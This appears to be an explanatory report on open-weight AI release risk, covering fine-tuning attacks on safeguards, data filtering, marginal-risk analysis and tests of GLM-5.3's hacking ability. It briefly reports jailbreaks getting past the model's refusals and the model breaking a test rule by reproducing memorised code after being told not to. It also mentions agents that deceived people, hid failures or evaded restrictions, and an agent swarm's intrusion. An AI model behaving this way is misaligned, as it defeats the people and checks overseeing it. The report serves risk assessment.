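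Cybersecurity training had much less effect. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that involved breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs, and held back professional-level challenges for the final test. The model's score on these rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching source code for flaws, but would be hard to hide on a live system.

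The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. These problems had little to do with hacking, which explains why training on hacking made so little difference. But this is not very reassuring about later models, because one with better general skill at long tasks would need no special training to overcome them. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2 was getting as far through AISI's simulated networks as a leading closed model from the previous autumn.

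OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results as part of the release decision and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and decided that it would not. Wallace and colleagues were slightly more cautious, writing that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

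The comparison with other open-weight models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, since OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models or give them the same tools. Other choices make it look less dangerous, because the training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The margin in biology may also have been thin, since OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in that area as a precaution only a month earlier.

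Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open-weight models, because a series of releases could reach High through small steps that each looked harmless.

OpenAI chose the attacker's budget, did the training and judged the result, so the conclusion is mostly its own. It had good reason not to publish the fine-tuned copies, but an outside group with enough money could fine-tune the public weights itself. If that group got a higher score, OpenAI's estimate would need to be raised.

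### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer would want to lower W(B) as well as measure it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues, proposed a way to do this during training. The developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, checks how much of the unwanted ability comes back, and adjusts the weights so that less comes back next time. The developer also trains the model on ordinary material to keep it useful. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their method was the first to withstand the attacks they tried, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible.

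Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024). According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the paper showed that small differences in an attacker's settings could defeat supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. The original tests had overrated the defences because they covered too few of an attacker's options. The highest score among the attacks tried is only a lower bound on W(B), so inventors who treat it as the maximum can easily overrate their defence.

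Che and colleagues also tested the 2024 method, and it resisted fine-tuning better than any other method they tested. The strongest attack brought the model's WMDP-Bio score back up to only 36%. But the model had also become nearly useless. Its rating for open-ended conversation had fallen from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2, and it often struggled to write fluent text.

Measured results for PATCHER, a newer defence, depend heavily on the test. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports one set of tests in which attacks succeeded 0.7% of the time against a model with PATCHER and 1.3% of the time against the baseline model, so the attack was weak even without the defence. Under a harsher setting, attacks succeeded 61.0% of the time with PATCHER and 67.5% of the time against the baseline. The 0.7% figure alone would therefore be badly misleading,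 although PATCHER did better in some other tests.

Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences, often testing them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks, defences and measures of usefulness in one public toolkit so that people can compare defences on equal terms. This should make exaggerated claims easier to spot, though attackers can use methods outside the toolkit. Tse and colleagues still say that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes others can make to a model.

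### Leaving the knowledge out

Tamper-resistant training tries to block access to something the model has already learned. The alternative is to keep the model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing texts about sensitive biology from the training data and then training models from scratch. O'Brien works at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and several of his co-authors work at AISI.

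They designed the filter to use little computing power, since a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. They first used a language model to list suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then searched every training document for those terms, and over 90% contained too few to need further checking. The strong filter deleted the rest, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a smaller, more specialised set used at the end. The weak filter treated the main data the same way, but used a small classifier to check the suspicious documents in the final set. The classifier kept many harmless ones, so this filter removed only 5.0% of that set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

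The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on relevant scientific text to try to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not teach the models the missing biology either, but it quickly weakened those safeguards.

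O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, a tiny fraction of the budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good data, though nobody knows how good it would have to be. The WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The argument is plausible for an amateur but much weaker for a state laboratory, which may already have the data.

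The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, with no apparent loss outside biology. Within biology, some loss of useful knowledge is unavoidable, because some of what helps a weapon maker also helps a vaccine researcher. The filters may also have had side effects that standard tests don't detect.

The defence failed when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. They could still use facts they hadn't learned in training, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up much of what it lacks. This is less worrying if the information is easy to find, since a person could have searched for it without the model. It matters more for someone who has the right papers but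 can't understand them.

Adding circuit-breaking, a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous material, prevented the model from using the summaries. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, on the theory that a model that had learned false facts would be harder to correct than one that had learned none. This didn't clearly help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the fake papers taught them enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

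### Newer methods and larger models

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the obvious explanation for these results, that an attacker has to restore missing information. They trained O'Brien's models briefly on WMDP questions, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9% on those questions while the filtered one reached 58.5%. They then made a change to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same but made it learn faster. After training, this version reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

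The change removed only part of the advantage of filtering. On questions left out of the training, it raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The test was short, with only three runs for each model. Still, Rosati and colleagues have shown that filtering material out of a model's training data does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it later, and they prove this mathematically for a simple artificial case. Developers who rely on filtering should test against this kind of attack.

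In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go beyond filtering medical texts out of the training data by also training the model, at intervals, to be worse at predicting such texts. Their 1-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did. Rosati's objection may apply here too, since this result is also based on how slowly a model learns.

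Filtering training data keeps the removed knowledge from all users, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the model a general core and several small modules. During training, texts on virology mainly change the virology module, and deleting that module later removes most of what the model learned from them. The model also had modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules gave results close to those of training a separate filtered model for each set of permitted subjects, with a fifth of the compute needed to train five such models.

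Roland and colleagues designed this for companies that want to give different users access to different abilities. An open-weight developer could adapt it by publishing the core and sharing the virology module only with approved laboratories. Users who downloaded the core couldn't switch the module on, because its weights wouldn't be in the file. A single leak of the module would permanently end this protection.

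The method also helps when hazardous documents are mislabeled, which no filter can fully prevent. If an ordinary filter misses a hazardous text, the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that, with a related technique, such texts still mostly changed the part of the model set aside for deletion.

A simpler way to serve both groups is to train two versions of the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then teach a second copy the missing material for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer, who has the data, and expensive for an attacker. Their proposal concerns closed models, but a developer could publish the filtered model's weights and keep the second copy private.

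The biggest gap in the evidence is whether any of this works on the largest models. The early signs are good. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend up to 5 billion. But a model that starts with less of the ability doesn't necessarily need more fine-tuning to gain it. Roland and colleagues did fine-tune their models to check, but they used about 0.5 million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien's team, and Amazon's Ergo is over 200 times larger than their largest model.

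The one result from a leading developer is discouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected gpt-oss to be worse at biology, but it wasn't. This suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't refute O'Brien's result, because halving the data is much milder than removing it and the two models differed in other ways.

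Some developers of models trained on genetic sequences and proteins already filter the training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes has since improved some of its hazardous abilities. There is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so nobody can say how much the filter had limited those abilities.

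### Which hazards filtering suits

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, such as the details of laboratory work with a particular virus. A model can't easily deduce these details from general principles, and a developer can remove most of the papers that contain them without spoiling the model for other users. It also helps if the material is hard to find, because a filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt.

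Filtering training data works badly on tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than ordinary ones. They guess that this is because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge. A model can learn to comply with a harmful request from a few examples, whatever data it was trained on before.

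General skills such as programming are the hardest to filter out of training data. A model learns to program from millions of harmless files, and programming is one of the main reasons people want these models. Much of the skill needed to find and exploit a flaw in a program is also needed to repair it. A developer could remove hacking tutorials, but the gpt-oss tests suggest that the model was not limited by a lack of hacking knowledge.

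The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built does little to change this. They filled it with material from academic papers and measured success mainly by how badly the model predicted similar papers after the module was removed. That is a reasonable test of whether a model knows the literature, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can break into a computer. The developer of a strong open-weight coding model therefore has no proven way to remove the dangerous capabilities, and the decision to publish must depend mostly on the estimate of W(B).

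## How much does open release add to the risk of harm?

Publishing a dangerous model adds little risk if criminals already have a tool that works as well. Researchers call the risk that a release adds to what is already possible its marginal risk, and much of the disagreement is about what counts as already possible.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step way to assess marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. The table gives the steps with one of the paper's examples, the use of AI models to find software flaws automatically.

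| Step | What to establish | Their answer for automated flaw-finding in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Anyone from a lone hacker to a state-backed group |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm is possible without open models | Attackers already use automated tools, such as programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders who run the same tools first |
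| Added risk | What open models add to this | No known case of criminals using open models this way |
| Ease of defence | How well defenders can adapt | Fairly well, since models also help them find flaws and spot attacks |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What has to be true for the answer to hold | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and better models don't tip the balance towards attackers |

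Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little to this risk at the time. They stated their assumptions so that others could see when the conclusion might no longer hold. The stronger models of 2026 have put the last assumption in doubt.

The same steps gave the opposite answer for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 of them with older software. Open image models still added a lot to the risk, because someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and then share it with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. Social media companies can take the images down, but usually only after someone has posted them.

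In biology, how much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. An open model can give accurate information about germs that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack, compared with internet access. Those studies used the models of the time, so their findings may not apply to newer ones.

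Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six. They concluded that none of the six showed, on its own, that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong. Their group included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all favour openness, but their demand for a comparison is still reasonable.

The framework covers only threats that someone has already thought of. It also has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, so a developer could complete all six steps and still not know whether to publish.

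### Why small risks can add up

The main objection to the framework is that each release can look harmless next to the previous one while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a government allows any release that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by less than one percentage point. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the chance by 0.9 points, all ten pass and the chance rises by nine points in total.

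If r₀ is the risk before any releases and rₙ is the risk after n of them, then:

marginal risk of release n = rₙ − rₙ₋₁

cumulative risk = rₙ − r₀

The total risk from open releases is the sum of the risk each one adds (its marginal risk), so limiting the marginal risk of each release doesn't limit the total. Wallace and colleagues gave this warning about their own comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models.

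If two developers plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its release adds almost no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. By this reasoning, neither developer is responsible for the increase in risk, although together they cause it.

A developer can reply that it controls only its own releases. If people can already download a comparable model, withholding a second one leaves the first available and deprives users of whatever good the second would do. Defenders also repair flaws and improve their tools between releases, so r can fall as well as rise. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst doesn't have to compare a release with last month's best open model.

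This reply is convincing for a model when comparable ones are already available. It is much weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, and for a government, whose rules can affect many releases at once. The obvious remedy is to compare each model twice, first with what is available now and then with a fixed starting point, such as the tools people had in 2023. The second comparison gets harder every year because defences and much else keep changing, but without it nobody is tracking the total risk added by successive releases.

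### The tests of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best recent case to study because the American government and Anthropic, a competitor, both tested it within weeks of its release. Z.ai had warned about the model's hacking ability and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports Anthropic's tests.

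One of these tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model tries to turn a flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. At the highest of five levels, the exploit can run any command on the target. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached that level when the benchmark was new.

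Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

In Anthropic's second test, which is private, a model must achieve a "control-flow hijack", which means taking over the order in which a program carries out its instructions. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview scored 6%, and that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. The difference between the two GLM models could be luck, because if they were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would go to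 GLM-5.3 about one time in sixteen. The zeros for several other models make luck less likely.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent a day finding unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

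GLM-5.3 as released refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests, depending on the technique.

### How far to trust the results

Anthropic gains if customers and governments think open-weight models are dangerous, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing at the time. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, announced in April, rather than with its newer model, Mythos 5. Z.ai's own figures did include Mythos 5. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

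The results for GLM-5.3 are nevertheless fairly credible. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model and repeat the ExploitBench test, whose code is also public. Mythos Preview's score is harder to check because Anthropic decides who may use the model. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier across its cyber tests, and Kumari reports that Anthropic considered its own findings broadly consistent with that estimate. CAISI doesn't share Anthropic's commercial interest, although it works for a government that wants American companies to stay ahead.

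The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 longer attacks that required planning several steps and moving through a simulated network. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. These results suggest that GLM-5.3 is closer to the best closed models at building a single exploit than at carrying out a whole attack.

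Memory can inflate some of these scores. Irregular's testers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model had reconstructed code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but that wouldn't help it find a flaw that had been there all along. ExploitBench has a similar weakness, since its flaws are public and a model may have read about them in training. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the scores themselves.

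### What GLM-5.3 added

GLM-5.3 added a lot to the risk compared with other open-weight models. The strongest earlier ones couldn't do Anthropic's second test at all. But eWeek reports that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same 700-billion-parameter base model, so the improvement came from further training. A well-funded attacker could therefore have trained GLM-5.2 to do more than it did as released, and its score of zero understated its worst-case capability. Few criminal groups could pay for that training or would know how to do it, but the release of GLM-5.3 let them get the result for free.

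GLM-5.2 had itself caused concern two months earlier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' worries that it made advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible. Counting only the risk added between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 leaves out any risk that GLM-5.2 had already added.

Closed models already had this ability, but GLM-5.3's open release gave more people access to it. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. CAISI measured the four-month lag against a frontier that includes models available only to vetted users. For an attacker who couldn't pass the vetting, GLM-5.3 would have been closer to the best model they could get, and no one would have been monitoring how they used it.

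How much open release adds to the risk depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and a determined attacker might think of other techniques. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe just because they are closed. They also point out that looking for flaws in software is often legitimate, so the developer of a closed model has trouble telling a criminal from a security tester even when it can read every message.

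Compared with having no AI model, how much risk open release adds depends on the attacker. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of these flaws without advanced models. An intelligence agency with a team of experts mainly gains speed, while a small criminal group without such a team could gain much more. The $20.40 exploit suggests how much, but an Anthropic researcher chose the flaws and supplied the information about them, so the test doesn't show what a beginner could have done in 20 minutes.

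Cost may also limit the gain. Tom's Hardware argues that running the full model with its refusals removed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That rules out someone with only a laptop, but not someone who can rent servers. The Flash version is also less than half the size.

Z.ai's decision is most usefully compared with selling GLM-5.3 only through an API. Z.ai could then have earned money from the model and let many defenders use it, while still closing the accounts of people who abused it. Publishing the weights added the uses that Z.ai would have blocked, as well as legitimate uses by customers who couldn't or wouldn't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. A government worried about the overall trend needs an earlier baseline, because this comparison leaves out everything that hosted models have already made easier.

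On the evidence, GLM-5.3 probably added meaningful risk from people who have some skill but have no team and cannot get the help they need from a closed model. It added less risk from states, and how much it helps complete beginners is unknown.

### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In software, an attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But defenders often have advantages too. A company can search its own code before releasing it and add extra layers of security in case one fails. Kapoor and colleagues thought that analysing warning signs very quickly would help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

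After finding a possible flaw, a defender still has to confirm it and get it repaired. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, cites earlier research on the CyberGym benchmark in which manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws. Z.ai's own register listed 2,436 findings from its work with GLM-5.3, of which it had disclosed 53 by 18 August. Some delay is normal because researchers usually give maintainers time to repair a flaw before publishing it. An attacker doesn't have to wait, and can discard hundreds of false leads once one works.

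How quickly flaws are repaired therefore matters more than who finds the most. A browser company can send an update to most of its users within days. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it, and a better model won't help much if nobody can install a repair. The same open release could make browsers safer while leaving hospitals worse off.

Closed models can also refuse to help defenders. In July 2026 intruders broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. OpenAI later found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff respond, so the staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Such refusals are hard to avoid because a request to analyse attack code looks much like a request to write some. A company that runs a model on its own machines can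 also examine passwords and private records without sending them to an outside supplier.

Hugging Face's experience is a good example of what defenders can lose when they depend entirely on closed models, but it is weaker evidence for openly releasing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was enough in that case. Closed developers could also prevent many refusals of defenders' requests by approving security teams in advance, although a small company might not think to apply until it was already under attack.

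Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that biology favours the attacker. A virus spreads by itself, while a defence has to reach huge numbers of people. Vaccines take time to develop and manufacture, and some people will refuse them. A software company can replace a faulty program on a million machines far more quickly than a government can vaccinate a million people.

The argument assumes that the attacker can make the virus. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle, since growing and handling a pathogen also takes materials and practical skill. A model would have to help with that practical work to add much risk.

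Cybersecurity and biology also differ in how many people need AI models for defence. Almost every organisation has to defend its computers, so restricting a good cyber model keeps it from many people who need it. Far fewer people design vaccines, and governments already know many of the laboratories where they work, so private access could meet their needs. The case for open release is therefore considerably weaker for dangerous biology than for cybersecurity.

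### Recorded misuse

Fake sexual imagery is the clearest documented harm from open models. Kapoor and colleagues report that by early 2024 people had used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and that in several cases this had harmed the people depicted. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find software flaws. Criminal websites advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. The results for GLM-5.3 come from controlled tests, so they don't show that criminals have succeeded either.

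Criminals and spies misuse closed models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the attacks, banned the accounts and warned the organisations.

Misuse of closed models is easier to detect, so a higher number of known cases doesn't show that they are more dangerous. Anthropic found this group because it could see what its customers were doing. If the attackers had run GLM-5.3 on their own servers, Z.ai would have seen nothing. Investigators might have found traces on the victims' computers, but often could not have told from them which model the attackers had used, if any.

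Some information about how people use open-weight models is still available. Download sites count downloads, and researchers can find modified models that people publish. According to Kumari, several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. A company that hosts open-weight models knows which ones its customers use, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such companies to detect abuse. A company that only rents out servers may know no more than that a customer is using a lot of chips. Researchers can't tell from any of this how many people tried to use a model for an attack and failed, which they would need to know to estimate how much the model helps attackers.

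Few attacks are known to have involved open-weight language models, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. It would be stronger evidence if police often recovered attackers' computers and found no such models on them.

### Loss of control

So far the danger has come from people who use a model to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. Kapoor and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they considered AI takeover scenarios speculative. Tse and colleagues considered it in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, and found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

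Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion because it publishes weights, but the public record is consistent with it. The Straits Times reports that Reuters had found at least 20 studies of agents built on Chinese models that deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. There was no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operator's control on its own, while American companies had reported incidents with rogue agents. This doesn't show that open-weight models are safer, because the American companies had stronger models and a person whose private agent misbehaves has little reason to announce it.

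GLM-5.3 has shown at least one behavior that worries people. In a test, Irregular explicitly told it not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Breaking a rule in a test is much less serious than escaping human control, but the same behavior would matter more in an agent with access to a company's network.

Some opponents of open release argue that nobody can keep a model aligned, meaning reliably pursuing the aims people intend, once it is outside central control. A developer that found its published model deceiving users couldn't switch off the copies, and someone might deliberately tell an unrestrained copy to act on its own. A closed model would have to steal its own weights to copy itself elsewhere, while an agent running on an open-weight model could download the published weights.

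Under central control, one mistake by the developer can affect every user at once. With open weights, each operator can shut down its own copy, and operators can adapt the model so that fewer of them share the same faults. Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about reliance on a single model in general. The argument is less persuasive if most people run the same popular release almost unchanged.

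The disagreement depends largely on whether developers can finish aligning a model before release. If training could make a model reliably safe, an unmodified copy on a stranger's server would be as safe as one on the developer's. But if safety depends on people monitoring the model and correcting problems as they appear, open release means that no organisation can do this for every copy. Current developers, including closed ones, rely on monitoring and frequent updates, which supports the second view. However, an organisation that can monitor and correct every copy may still fail to do so in time, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

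## How does openness change competition between developers?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but also leaves the leading developer less time to make its system safe.

Bostrom was writing mainly about shared code and research, before large language models took their present form. Another company's code lets a rival train its own model, while the weights alone give it a finished model that it can use at once but can't improve much without a lot of computing power.

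### Bostrom's argument

The part of the argument about safety has four steps:

1. When developers share their methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data.
2. More of them get close to the best systems, so the leader's margin shrinks.
3. A leader with a small margin can't pause for safety work, or accept a safety measure that makes its system less capable, without losing the lead.
4. Among many close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for all of them to agree to wait.

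Suppose a developer can build and test an essential control only after the rest of its system is finished, and building and testing it takes six months. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but a less careful rival may overtake a developer with a two-month lead.

Bostrom also thought openness could help. Outsiders could work on safety, and he suspected this would improve safety more than performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about what it can do. Developers would also have less reason to rush if they expected to share the benefits even after losing the race. He clearly favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but was much less sure about sharing code and research, especially close to the arrival of very advanced AI.

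### Whether open releases help rivals catch up

The short lag between closed and open-weight models doesn't prove that open releases helped anyone catch up. Developers who are behind also read published research, hire experienced staff and train their models on the outputs of other models, which is called distillation.

Open weights help companies that want a good model for a particular job. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review found companies and universities using OpenAI's models to produce training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. These companies and universities could skip the most expensive stage of training because Alibaba had already paid for it.

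Having a model's weights helps a competitor reach the frontier less than having the algorithms behind it would. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that its author and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a leading developer. The author is less worried now because people with open weights can use a model but not improve on it. That is slightly too strong, since another rich company could have trained GLM-5.2 further, as Z.ai did.

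Recent reports support the view that computing power is the main constraint. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects this gap to grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is already late. Both reports depend on unnamed sources. If they are right, free access to other developers' models and methods doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

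### Prices

Open models seem to make AI cheaper. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, reports Mozilla's estimate that they account for about a third of the world's AI work but bring in about 4% of the money. If both figures cover the same market, the same amount of work costs about twelve times as much on a closed model. The difference for a given task is probably smaller, because customers likely use closed models for the hardest and most expensive jobs. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer, and Mozilla campaigns for openness.

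It is less clear whether open models have forced closed developers to cut their prices. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* (July 2026) found that businesses were looking at open models because of high bills. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (July 2026) reported that corporate customers were still paying Anthropic's premium prices.

### Whether closed developers release sooner

There is much less evidence for the part of Bostrom's argument that matters most for safety. A closed developer's nearest rivals are usually other closed developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one widely used index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. If Anthropic paused development for six months to work on safety, one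 of those American companies would probably overtake it before Moonshot did. Ending open releases would therefore remove only some of the competitive pressure.

Open models could still add to that pressure by taking customers. A bank that needs a model to sort emails may switch to a cheap open one even if the closed one is better. The closed developer then has to offer something clearly better to justify its price, which gives it a reason to release its next model quickly. No closed developer seems to have said that it shortened its safety tests because of an open release, though it would have little reason to admit it.

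Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview shows that competition doesn't always force a developer to release a model widely. The company's lead over open-weight developers may have made it easier to restrict the release, which would be consistent with Bostrom's argument, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

### Concentrated control as a safety risk

Keeping models closed risks giving a few companies or governments too much power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review).

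Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear in the near future could be too dangerous to open, at least at first. On this view, concentration of power is a serious drawback of keeping a model closed, but it might be worth accepting for the most dangerous models.

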